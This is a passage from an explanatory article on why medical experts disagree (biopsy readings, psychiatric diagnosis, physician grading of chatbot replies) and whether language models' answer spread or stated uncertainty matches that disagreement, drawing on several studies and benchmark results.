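| Source of the split | In the biopsy | What a further check would find |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that supports several readings | The cells have features of both atypia and early cancer | The split remains after everyone has seen all the evidence and explained their reading |
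| Missing information | The panel has one slide, and another stain would settle the matter | The split closes when the stain arrives |
| Unclear categories or instructions | Nobody has fixed how much abnormal tissue counts as cancer | The split closes once the panel agrees on a definition |
| Steady differences between raters | Three of the ten call cancer earlier than their colleagues do | The same three lean the same way on other slides |
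| Slips by one rater | A tired pathologist misses a small group of cells | The same pathologist gives a different answer on another day |

A case is genuinely ambiguous only if the evidence supports several readings. It is resolvably ambiguous if information is missing or the categories are unclear. Consistent differences between experts are harder to classify, because a pathologist who diagnoses cancer on weaker evidence than colleagues do may be making mistakes or may reasonably consider a missed tumour worse than a needless operation. Slips are errors and don't belong in the reference distribution p*.

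A single round of votes cannot separate these sources, because each can produce the same 5–3–2 split. A study can tell them apart only by varying something, such as the information the readers have, the definitions they use or the day they read.

### What 115 pathologists made of the same slides

Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, with one slide per case. The biopsies fell into four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Three specialists had already settled on a reference diagnosis for every case by reading the slides alone, then meeting to discuss those on which they differed.

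The 115 pathologists matched the reference in 75.3 percent of their 6,900 readings, but in only 48 percent of their readings of atypia. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite these two figures as evidence of how widely doctors disagree. In a similar test, 49 pathologists read 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart, which makes it possible to compare disagreement between people with disagreement within one person:

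| Diagnosis | Matched the reference | Two pathologists agreed | One pathologist agreed with their own earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |

The overall figure of 75.3 percent probably understates agreement in everyday practice, because atypia made up 30 percent of the test cases but makes up only 4 to 10 percent of breast biopsies. The figure for atypia is also not an error rate. The three specialists' first readings of those cases matched their later consensus diagnosis only 80 percent of the time, and nobody has shown that their diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the other pathologists' do.

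Several of the five sources could also have contributed to disagreement in this test. Pathologists usually look at more than one slide and can order further stains, but here they had a single slide and could not get a second opinion. The organisers gave them no standard definitions of the categories. Some of the disagreement over atypia may therefore be resolvable, but the results do not show how much.

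Differences between pathologists explain less of the disagreement than differences between slides. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the reference 72 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for those who read at least 20. That 8-point gap is much smaller than the 48-point gap between atypia and invasive cancer. The pathologists also had some idea of which slides were difficult. They matched the reference in 63 percent of the readings for which they would have liked a second opinion and in 82 percent of the others.

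### How much of the disagreement lies within one reader?

Asking the same pathologist twice is like resampling a model with a new seed. For atypia, two readings by the same pathologist differed 47 percent of the time, and readings by two different pathologists differed 57 percent of the time. Using a second pathologist added only 10 points, so most of the disagreement was present even with a single reader. The pattern is similar for tuberculosis. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) cites figures in which radiologists disagreed with themselves 20 percent of the time and with colleagues 25 percent.

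Pathologists reversed themselves on 8 percent of invasive cancers and 47 percent of atypia cases. Carelessness alone would not explain this difference, because careless slips should be about as common on one kind of slide as on another.

A simple model explains the difference. Suppose a pathologist's impression of how abnormal a slide looks varies from day to day with a standard deviation of one unit, and the pathologist diagnoses cancer whenever the impression passes a fixed threshold. If the average impression of a slide is two units below the threshold, two readings differ about 4 percent of the time. If the average is exactly at the threshold, they differ half the time. The impression varies equally for both slides, but the variation changes the diagnosis much more often near the threshold.

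Self-disagreement therefore depends partly on the reader and partly on the slide. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between subjective and ambiguous cases. People may disagree with one another on a subjective case even though each would give the same answer every time. Gruber and colleagues expect each person's own answers to vary as well when a case is ambiguous. By that standard, atypia looks more ambiguous than subjective.

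One reading per person cannot show whether the experts are certain but disagree, or are each unsure. A 5–3–2 split could come from ten pathologists who are each certain, or from ten who would each divide 5–3–2 if they read the slide many times. Mutual information, the measure used for ensembles of models, would be 1.03 nats in the first case and zero in the second. Calculating it requires repeated readings from every pathologist, which most datasets lack.

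### Psychiatric diagnosis and missing information

Unlike pathologists, who look at the same slide, two clinicians who see the same psychiatric patient may hear different things. *DSM-5*, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, went through trials at 11 academic centres before publication. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians, neither of whom knew of any earlier diagnosis, interviewed each patient separately in their usual way and then completed a symptom checklist. The two interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

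Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients, 14 had a kappa of at least 0.40, which the researchers called good or very good. Six fell between 0.20 and 0.39, and three were below 0.20. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) but only 0.28 for major depression in adults, one of the most common diagnoses in the trials.

At the Houston site, clinicians diagnosed PTSD in 42 percent of patients, with a kappa of 0.69, and depression in 36 percent, with a kappa of 0.25. When one clinician diagnosed PTSD, the other therefore did so about 82 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for depression.

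The researchers attribute the low figure mainly to overlapping diagnoses, not to ambiguous symptoms. Many patients at Houston met the criteria for several disorders at once. If one clinician lists PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, and another decides that PTSD accounts for everything, they disagree on three diagnoses even though they may have observed exactly the same symptoms. Early editions of the manual had a strict ranking in which some diagnoses ruled out others, but later editions dropped much of it because it hid useful information. Part of the disagreement over depression is therefore about how many diagnoses to write down, which a clearer rule could settle.

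Kappa also varied widely between sites. For borderline personality disorder it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston, and for bipolar I disorder it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. If each disorder had a fixed level of ambiguity, these values should have been closer, although the sites' patients and clinicians also differed.

A more direct test is to vary what the second clinician hears. In a study of 339 psychiatric patients, a second clinician listened to a recording of the original interview for 49 patients, and mean kappa was 0.80. For 218 patients, the second clinician conducted a new interview, and mean kappa was 0.47. Patients' own reports of their symptoms stayed highly stable, and changes in those reports were not associated with changes in diagnosis. So most of the gap probably comes from what the interviewers asked and how they followed up. Using a recording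 somewhat inflates agreement, because the listener hears only answers to the questions the first clinician chose to ask.

Fixing the questions in advance doesn't remove the problem. HealthDay's *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses* (2026) reports a review in which Weiyi Xie and colleagues pooled 46 studies of standardised interviews, with 8,146 participants. Kappa between a first and second interview averaged 0.69. Results varied so much between studies that this average is a poor guide to any one diagnosis or clinic.

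Under the definition of genuine ambiguity, the people who disagree must have the same information. In the *DSM-5* trials, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, so they did not have the same information, and a low kappa cannot establish that a patient's case was ambiguous.

### 60,896 judgments of chatbot replies

The largest attempt to trace medical disagreement to its sources uses HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for evaluating chatbots. Part of HealthBench records how physicians graded the chatbots' replies, and Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation and a chatbot's reply, then marked whether the reply met one of 34 criteria. Each combination of conversation, reply and criterion is a case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the 29,511 cases.

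The analysis first divides the variance of the yes-or-no marks into three parts:

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder, at the level of the case | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician component measures how lenient each physician is overall, and it is very small. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of splits by only 0.06 percentage points. However, this component misses physicians who are strict about only one kind of case, such as replies that fail to send someone to an emergency department. Those consistent differences end up in the remainder.

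Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the whole remainder as two kinds of noise, using terms from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021). Pattern noise is variation in how particular people react to particular cases, and occasion noise is variation within one person from one occasion to the next. This interpretation overstates the disagreement. The model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes the difference between good replies, which both physicians pass, and bad ones, which both fail.

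The rate of splits allows a rough correction. If two physicians differ on about 22 percent of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11, which is about 61 percent of the total. The same figures imply a kappa of just under 0.4. That is still a lot of disagreement, but 81.8 percent overstates its share of the variance.

A second analysis avoids the problem by modelling the splits directly. The criterion accounted for between 3.6 and 6.9 percent of the variance in whether physicians split, depending on the method. Medical specialty explained almost none of it, and none of the 300 pairwise comparisons between specialties was significant after correction for the number of tests. The splits therefore depend mostly on the particular combination of conversation, reply and criterion, or on chance.

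### Does missing information matter more than ambiguity?

Some HealthBench conversations also carry tags that a separate group of physicians agreed on. The tags distinguish reducible uncertainty, such as missing context or an unclear question, from irreducible uncertainty, where medicine itself has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas could match them to 8,526 cases:

| Tag on the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
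|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only irreducible uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Any reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds ratio of 2.55 is the odds of a split with reducible uncertainty (0.28/0.72, or 0.39) divided by the odds without any uncertainty (0.15). In a separate set of tags, physicians also split more often on cases that lacked enough context (35.3 percent) than on those that had enough (25.8 percent).

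Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that missing information contributes more to disagreement than inherent clinical ambiguity does. If that also held for diagnosis, a split panel would usually mean that someone should ask another question, and genuine ambiguity would be a minor concern.

But these physicians were grading chatbot replies rather than diagnosing patients, so their grades can miss real medical ambiguity. If a user asks about a treatment on which the trials conflict, two physicians might well prescribe differently yet agree that the reply admits the evidence is mixed. Consistent with this, physicians disagreed least often (19.2 percent) on the group of cases about hedging, meaning whether a reply expresses the right amount of doubt.

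The odds ratio of 2.55 is open to a similar objection. Physicians who agree entirely about the medicine could still grade a response differently because they disagree about whether a good chatbot should ask for an important detail the user left out or answer on a reasonable assumption. Physicians split most often on cases about seeking context, at 30.0 percent. The comparison of tags does not adjust for the criterion, so part of the effect may come from unclear standards for chatbots rather than from missing facts about patients.

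The tags also explain only about 3.4 percent of the variation in splits, so most of it has no known cause. Some must be occasion noise, which is a physician's inconsistency in grading the same case. The data can't show how much, because no physician graded a case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that it could make up 20 to 40 percent of the unexplained variation, citing the pathologists who agreed with themselves on only 53 percent of atypia cases. Atypia was by far the least repeatable of the four breast diagnoses, so the estimate is little more than a guess. Having so few graders adds more noise, since 94.1 percent of cases had exactly two, and two physicians from an evenly divided profession will agree half the time.

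The result for reducible uncertainty is still useful to anyone building a panel because it fits the psychiatric data, in that people who have to fill in missing information themselves do so differently from one another. The null result for irreducible uncertainty doesn't hold for the biopsy, since pathologists who had to name a diagnosis agreed far less on atypia than on invasive cancer.

### Signal or error?

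People who label data for machine learning face the same question on a larger scale. Usually, the majority label is kept and the others are discarded. Gruber and colleagues survey the reaction against this practice. Aroyo and Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that the idea of one true label per item is a myth, and that disagreement reveals ambiguous content, vague guidelines and differences between annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had people use a slider to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and argued that models should predict the whole distribution of judgments. Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences that are plausible and not mistakes.

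Good evidence supports keeping the minority labels. Annotators differ even on tasks that look objective, such as marking the parts of speech in a sentence. In an experiment by Peterson and colleagues (2019) that the survey cites, image classifiers trained on the full distribution of labels performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images, so the disagreement was not pure noise.

However, people mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones, so a classifier can learn from their mistakes which photographs are hard to read. The experiment is therefore evidence that disagreement depends on the item, but it doesn't show that every minority label is defensible.

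Other researchers, among them Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), treat disagreement mainly as noise, and one of the breast biopsies shows why. It was mostly DCIS with a tiny area of invasive cancer, which two of the three specialists missed when they read the slide independently. At the meeting, the panel confirmed that the cancer was invasive. A majority vote would have recorded the wrong diagnosis. Treating the split as human label variation would have been little better, because it would have given two thirds of the probability to a diagnosis that both specialists abandoned once they knew where to look.

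Gruber and colleagues take a middle position that fits the medical data better than either extreme. They argue that observed variation in labels is a mixture of signal and error, and that much of the literature on label distributions has overlooked the error. They also warn against circular reasoning, in which researchers infer from disagreement that a task is subjective and then use its subjectivity to explain the disagreement. Anyone who calls a biopsy ambiguous merely because pathologists disagree about it risks the same circularity.

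Asking annotators for their reasons can help separate errors from genuine variation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain their labels, then had people judge in a second round whether each label and explanation were valid. A label that fails this check is probably an error, while one that passes is a candidate for genuine variation. For the biopsy, a pathologist who called the tissue cancerous would have to point to the features that justify that reading, and colleagues who called it benign would have to accept that a competent person could see it that way.

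This is a better test of ambiguity than asking a panel to reach a consensus. A panel that must give one diagnosis will do so even if the case is ambiguous, and a member with doubts may defer to a senior colleague. Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that annotators who choose the same label sometimes do so for different reasons, so even the members of a unanimous panel may have read the case differently.

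### Predicting where experts will split

If disagreement depends on the case, a program should be able to predict it without asking several experts. Raghu and colleagues tried this with photographs of the retina. Doctors grade them for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (the most advanced). Patients at grade 3 or above need to see a specialist. Most images in the dataset had one to three grades. The doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a referral in more than 20 percent of the images.

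The main target was the probability that two grades drawn at random from those given to an image will differ:

U = 1 − Σ p(c)²

Here p(c) is the share of doctors who gave grade c. For a 5–3–2 split, U is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.62. Raghu and colleagues sorted the images into high and low disagreement and compared two ways of predicting which group an image belongs to. The direct method, which trains a model to predict disagreement itself, had an AUROC of 0.78. The indirect method, which trains a classifier to predict the distribution of grades and then measures the spread of that distribution, had an AUROC of 0.73, or 0.77 after improvements.

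The gap is small, but its cause matters for any method that computes disagreement from a predicted distribution. Doctors often know things that are not in the image, such as the patient's medical history. Suppose two patients have identical-looking photographs, but their histories lead every doctor to give one of them grade 1 and the other grade 3. The doctors never disagree, so the true U is zero for both patients. The indirect method uses a classifier that sees only the photographs, so it predicts grades 1 and 3 with equal probability and gets a U of 0.5. The direct method averages the disagreement for each patient and gets zero. Raghu and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of measures that includes entropy, the indirect method is biased in this way whenever the model lacks information that the doctors have.

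They also tested the models on a smaller set of images. Each image typically had more than ten grades, mostly from specialists, and a diagnosis that three doctors had agreed on after discussion. The models had to rank the images by how far the individual grades lay from the agreed diagnosis. The direct models' rankings were about as good as rankings based on a sample of five doctors' grades.

The approach did not carry over to HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict splits from features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, and reached an AUROC of 0.58. With embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, the AUROC was 0.485, no better than guessing. The small number of graders cannot fully explain this, because the retinal images had few grades too. Retinal grading uses one fixed scale, and the features that make an image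 hard to grade are visible in the image. In HealthBench, a split may depend on whether one sentence of a reply satisfies one clause of a criterion, which a general-purpose embedding can easily miss. The classifiers were also simple, so a stronger model might still be able to predict the splits.

Even an accurate predictor of disagreement would learn to find it regardless of its source. In another experiment, Raghu and colleagues blurred ordinary images and gave the blurrier ones noisier labels. Their direct method predicted which images would have conflicting labels with an AUROC of 0.85 on one dataset and 0.88 on another. The disagreement came entirely from the blur, so sharper images would have removed it.

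Real doctors gave one retinal image widely spread grades, but all gave a second image grade 1. After discussion, both images received grade 1, meaning no retinopathy. A program that flagged the disputed image would have been right to recommend a second opinion, but the discussion suggests that the image was hard to read, not that several grades were equally defensible.

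## Does a model's uncertainty rise on the cases that divide people?

A clinic that runs an entropy detector usually has no panel of pathologists to check its results against. If a model's answers varied more on the biopsies that divide experts, the clinic could at least treat high entropy as a sign that experts would disagree. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the link exists but is weak, and that its strength depends on which kind of uncertainty researchers measure.

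"Model uncertainty" can refer to three different quantities. Spread within a model is how much one model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, which is what semantic entropy measures. Spread across models is how much different models disagree. Stated uncertainty is what a model writes when asked how sure it is, or how experts would divide. One of these can be high while another is low. For example, one model might call a biopsy atypical ten times out of ten while another always calls it cancerous, and both might write that pathologists would be split.

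### Twelve models and a panel of emergency physicians

The closest medical test, *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), concerns urgency, not diagnosis. It asks how soon the person in each case should seek care, using patient messages, forum posts, chatbot conversations and short case descriptions. The options are to stay at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). Twenty emergency physicians took part, with five rating each case independently. They could choose two neighbouring levels if they found both equally reasonable.

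The researchers squared the number of levels between each pair of ratings and averaged the result over all pairs. They classified a case as ambiguous if its average was above 0.75. Three votes for B and two for C give 0.6, so that case is settled. A case with four votes for A and one for C is ambiguous, with an average of 1.6, even though the fifth physician may have misread the message. Of the 667 cases, 217 were ambiguous by this rule. In 70 of those, at least one physician would have kept the patient at home and another would have sent them to the emergency department.

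In April 2026, the researchers asked 12 models for the right level, five times per case at a temperature of 1. Two measures compare a model's five answers, P, with the physicians' ratings, Q. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

It averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint, M. Unlike the KL error of the earlier sections, it stays finite when a model never gives an answer that some physicians chose. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, or 0.69, for distributions with nothing in common. But it ignores the order of the levels, so mistaking an emergency for a case to watch at home costs no more than confusing B with C. The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account:

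W(P, Q) = |F_P(A) − F_Q(A)| + |F_P(B) − F_Q(B)| + |F_P(C) − F_Q(C)|

For example, F_P(B) is the share of the model's answers at level B or below. The result, which ranges from 0 to 3, is the average number of levels answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose five physicians choose A, B, C, C and D, and a model answers C every time. The cumulative shares at A, B and C are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for the physicians and 0, 0 and 1 for the model. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between them, 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.80. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.27.

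On the 217 ambiguous cases, the models' average divergence ranged from 0.245 to 0.327 and their average Wasserstein distance from 0.816 to 0.957. The real models were therefore about as far from the physicians as the imaginary one that always answers C. Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that the models' answers were generally more concentrated than the physicians' judgments. Seven of the 12 show how little this had to do with ability:

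| Model | Correct on clear cases | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 0.266 | 0.899 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 0.252 | 0.957 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 0.277 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 0.247 | 0.857 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9% | 0.245 | 0.816 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 0.246 | 0.816 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 0.321 | 0.925 |

GPT-5.4's answers were no closer to the physicians' than those of the older GPT-4.1. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, came about as close as any, although it was wrong on 42 percent of the clear cases. A weak model may spread its answers across levels because it can't identify the right one, and that can bring it closer to a divided panel by accident.

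Part of each gap is noise, because five samples rarely reproduce the true proportions. Even a model whose answer probabilities exactly matched the physicians' split in the example would have an average divergence of about 0.11. The researchers also selected these cases because five physicians' ratings happened to disagree, so a second panel would probably agree somewhat more.

Pooling up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the divergence to 0.191. Some of that improvement comes from having more samples, and some from including the variation between models as well as within each one. Even so, in 91.2 percent of the ambiguous cases, more than half of the pooled answers agreed on one level, while the physicians' ratings had comparably low entropy in only 8.3 percent. The criteria differ (a majority for the models, entropy for the physicians), so the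 contrast may be smaller than it looks.

The models' usual answers seemed reasonable. When the researchers replaced one physician at a time with a model's most frequent answer, agreement within the panel rose slightly for all 12 models.

The study reports these distances only for the ambiguous cases, so it shows that the models' answers varied too little there, but not whether they varied more than on clear cases.

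### Describing a dispute

GPT-5.4 did much better when it was given the panel's ratings. Linzmayer and colleagues showed it each ambiguous case with the ratings and asked it to explain where the uncertainty lay, then choose a level. For 20 of the most divided cases, an emergency physician from outside the panel chose a level and then scored GPT-5.4's explanation of the uncertainty from 1 to 5, without knowing that a model had written it. The mean score was 4.75, and no explanation scored below 4.

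The reviewer nevertheless agreed with GPT-5.4's chosen level in only 10 of the 20 cases and with the panel's median in 6. In one case, a person may have been exposed to a bat. The reviewer and GPT-5.4 both thought the decision depended on whether the bat could have touched the person's skin, but the reviewer chose to keep the person at home and GPT-5.4 chose the emergency department.

So a model can describe a disagreement that its sampled answers do not reproduce. But describing a known dispute is easier than noticing one. The prompt gave GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings, and the answer format required a line on uncertainty, so the model had to name a point in dispute even if it would not have noticed one on its own.

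The researchers also tested whether GPT-5.4 was just following the ratings. They took 40 cases on which the physicians had agreed perfectly, half of them emergencies and half suitable for home monitoring, and attached split ratings borrowed from other cases. GPT-5.4 still chose the level the physicians had actually given in 32 of the 40, but it chose a less urgent level in 6 of the 20 emergencies. The test scored the chosen levels, so it provides little evidence of whether GPT-5.4 would have described these cases as uncertain without the false ratings.

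Many of the 20 disputes depended on a missing fact, such as whether a patient could swallow saliva or whether unequal pupils were new. These cases are ambiguous but resolvable, so the most useful response is probably to ask for the missing fact.

### Texts that divide human coders

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) measured spread both across models and within them on the same political texts. The three researchers drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a threat to security. They coded all 1,400 texts independently and disagreed on 395. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 (Mistral 7B) and April 2026 (GPT-5.5), coded the same texts with the same instructions.

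Their measure of spread across models is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is the two-category version of the measure U that Raghu and colleagues used for doctors' grades. With 13 models, the spread is 0.14 if one model differs from the rest and 0.26 if two do. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, the average spread rose from 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous to 0.250 on texts where they split. In the other seven, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. Disagreement across models was thus a fairly good guide to disagreement among people.

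Spread within a single model was much less dependable. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times on every text at a temperature of 1 and counted the texts on which a model's label changed at least once:

| Model | Release | Label changed, coders unanimous | Label changed, coders split | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | August 2025 | 11.2% | 40.6% | Yes |
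| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 13.1% | 30.8% | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | September 2024 | 1.0% | 6.0% | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | May 2024 | 11.9% | 15.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 2.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 0.9% | 2.0% | No |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 2.0% | 1.9% | No |

For GPT-OSS-20B, a changed label is useful evidence that the coders disagreed. At these rates, the coders would have disagreed on nearly 60 percent of the texts where its label changed, compared with 28 percent of all texts. But the model still gave the same label all ten times on about three fifths of the texts that split the coders. Gemma 3 27B did so on 98 percent of them, so an entropy detector built on that model would miss almost all the disagreement.

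Changing the prompt revealed more than changing the random seed. The researchers wrote 64 versions of each prompt by leaving out different parts of the instructions. For six of the seven models, including Gemma 3 27B but not Mistral 7B, labels varied significantly more across these versions on texts the coders had disagreed on. Changing the prompt probably revealed more because a model that gives one label a probability of 0.99 will repeat it under almost any seed, while changing the instructions can change the probability itself.

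Nakamura and colleagues take the shared pattern as evidence that the texts or the coding rules are ambiguous. Some of the ambiguity was certainly in the rules and could be resolved. When they wrote clearer instructions for one of the 14 studies, agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Some of the remaining pattern could also come from shared mistakes, since a long or badly written text may mislead both people and models.

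Three coders are also too few to identify every contested text. If a fifth of all qualified coders would dissent from the majority, three coders chosen at random will still all agree 52 percent of the time. Some of the "unanimous" texts are therefore probably contested, and the true contrast may be larger than the measured one.

### Correlations in other kinds of judgment

People often disagree about the emotions in a text, so emotion labels are a good way to test whether a model's uncertainty rises where people disagree. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people. They drew 40 answers per comment from each of four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared the entropy of the model's labels with the entropy of the people's labels. The rank correlation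 was between 0.20 and 0.24, where 1 would mean that both entropies ranked the comments identically and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated.

With so few labels per comment, the human entropy is noisy, which lowers any correlation with it. But noise can't explain most of the gap, because RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reached 0.47 on the same comments. Its developer had fine-tuned it on human labels from the same collection, an advantage the four general-purpose models lacked.

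The answers were sampled at four temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the correlation from 0.11 to 0.21 for Qwen3-8B, but it stayed at about 0.21 for GPT-5.4-mini. Repeated answers are nearly identical at a temperature of 0, so most of the entropy there probably came from within each answer, since the prompt let models list several emotions. GPT-5.4-mini's weak correlation with people's disagreement seems to have come from those lists, and repeated sampling did not strengthen it.

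Inoshita and colleagues warn that variation from temperature sampling is not the same as human disagreement. People disagree because they have different backgrounds and read a comment differently, whereas raising the temperature only makes a model give its less likely answers more often.

Another possibility is that a model's uncertainty rises on cases that are difficult for the model. The newest of these studies, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), offers some support for this. The researchers had five people judge whether a sentence follows from a photograph's caption, and then whether it follows from the photograph itself. They repeated this for 225 pairs and gave the same tasks to 13 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

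People disagreed about equally with the caption and with the photograph. Their mean entropy was 0.47 and 0.54 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' uncertainty, calculated from answer probabilities, was generally higher with the photograph, and their accuracy was lower. For Gemma 3 27B, accuracy fell from 83 to 55 percent. The extra uncertainty therefore probably reflects the models' difficulty with images rather than greater ambiguity. Across the items, model uncertainty was only weakly related to human uncertainty.

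They also asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. With the caption, average confidence was 5.4 when all five people agreed and still 4.7 when they split three to two. Most people on a divided panel were fairly sure of their own answers. In that respect, a model that gives the same answer every time resembles a single member of the panel, and its samples shouldn't be expected to reproduce the whole panel's range of answers. But confident people are not always consistent, as the pathologists' reversals on atypia suggest.

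*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on offensive and hateful posts. It found that uncertainty rose as annotators disagreed more, although the link was weak in some datasets. Some of this rise is likely built into the uncertainty score, which measures the mismatch between a model's prediction and each annotator's label. If a model gives one label a probability of 0.9, the mismatch is small when every annotator chose that label and larger when the annotators are divided, even though the model's probabilities are the same.

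Lai and colleagues also looked at "ghost predictions", in which a model chooses a label that no annotator chose. The larger models were more confident in these than the smaller ones were. A ghost prediction is not always an error, because three of the four datasets had only five or six annotators per post on average, and another annotator might have chosen the model's label. Even so, a detector needs the model to have low confidence in labels that nobody chose.

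### What post-training does to the spread

Training may explain part of this. A model first learns to predict text, then goes through post-training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check. The two stages favour different behaviour on ambiguous cases.

Suppose that each training example for the biopsy on which pathologists split 5–3–2 records the reading of one pathologist chosen at random. Text prediction minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model gives the three readings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the model is instead trained to score one point whenever its answer matches the recorded reading, answering in the same proportions as the pathologists scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38 points on average. Always giving the most common reading, "atypical", scores 0.5. A reward for matching a single answer therefore pushes the model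 towards repeating the most common one.

Two earlier results fit this account. Instruction-tuned models gave single answers to ambiguous questions in tests by Tomov and colleagues, and GPT-4.1 answered "heads" every time. Only Tomov and colleagues also tested base models for comparison.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested the related question of whether post-training affects how well a model predicts how people will split. They compared the 2025 DeepSeek-R1 family, which learned to reason at length by solving problems with checkable answers, with conversational models built on the same base models. The models, which had 8 to 671 billion parameters, were prompted to consider possible disagreement and predict how annotators had judged hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies.

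The researchers obtained each prediction either by asking the model what share of annotators would say yes or by asking it for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. The stated share matched human disagreement better in 95 percent of 120 comparisons, while sampling was better at predicting the majority label. This is the clearest direct evidence that a model's stated uncertainty and the spread of its sampled answers are different quantities, and it is consistent with GPT-5.4's good descriptions of disputes among physicians.

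On texts that strongly divided the annotators, the reasoning-trained models predicted the split better than their conversational counterparts in only 9 of 50 comparisons, though the difference was modest. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the reasoning-trained models' stated estimates of the split were off by 0.25 on average across the five datasets. Conversational models were off by 0.21 when told to reason step by step and by 0.26 when they answered directly. Reasoning therefore seems to help, and the training on checkable answers is the more likely cause of the reasoning-trained models' worse predictions. On randomly chosen texts, the results were mixed.

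Ni and colleagues also read a sample of 40 responses on which a reasoning-trained model and its conversational counterpart differed. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning-trained model concentrated on the annotation guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way. The conversational model paid more attention to differences between annotators.

Better calibration would not necessarily fix this. Suppose 60 percent of annotators choose one label, and the answer key records it as correct. A model that is 100 percent confident in that label makes no calibration error on that item, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40 percent of annotators who chose differently. The researchers use this argument to reconcile their result with other evidence that reasoning training improves calibration.

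The evidence on post-training is still thin. Ni and colleagues did not test base models, so they could not measure how much post-training had narrowed the spread. Their models also date from 2025 or earlier. The AcuityBench and political science studies include models from as late as April 2026, but neither compares a model before and after post-training. Within AcuityBench, the newer models did not clearly match the physicians better than the older ones.

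Training can also help a model predict human disagreement if it uses the full range of people's labels. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small model, to predict the share of annotators who said yes. Its predictions were off by only 0.16 on average on the strongly divided texts. It beat the large models on emotions and chatbot replies but not on hate speech. The method needs thousands of items that several people have labelled independently, and few medical specialties have such data.

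## What does an uncertainty filter catch and miss in medical use?

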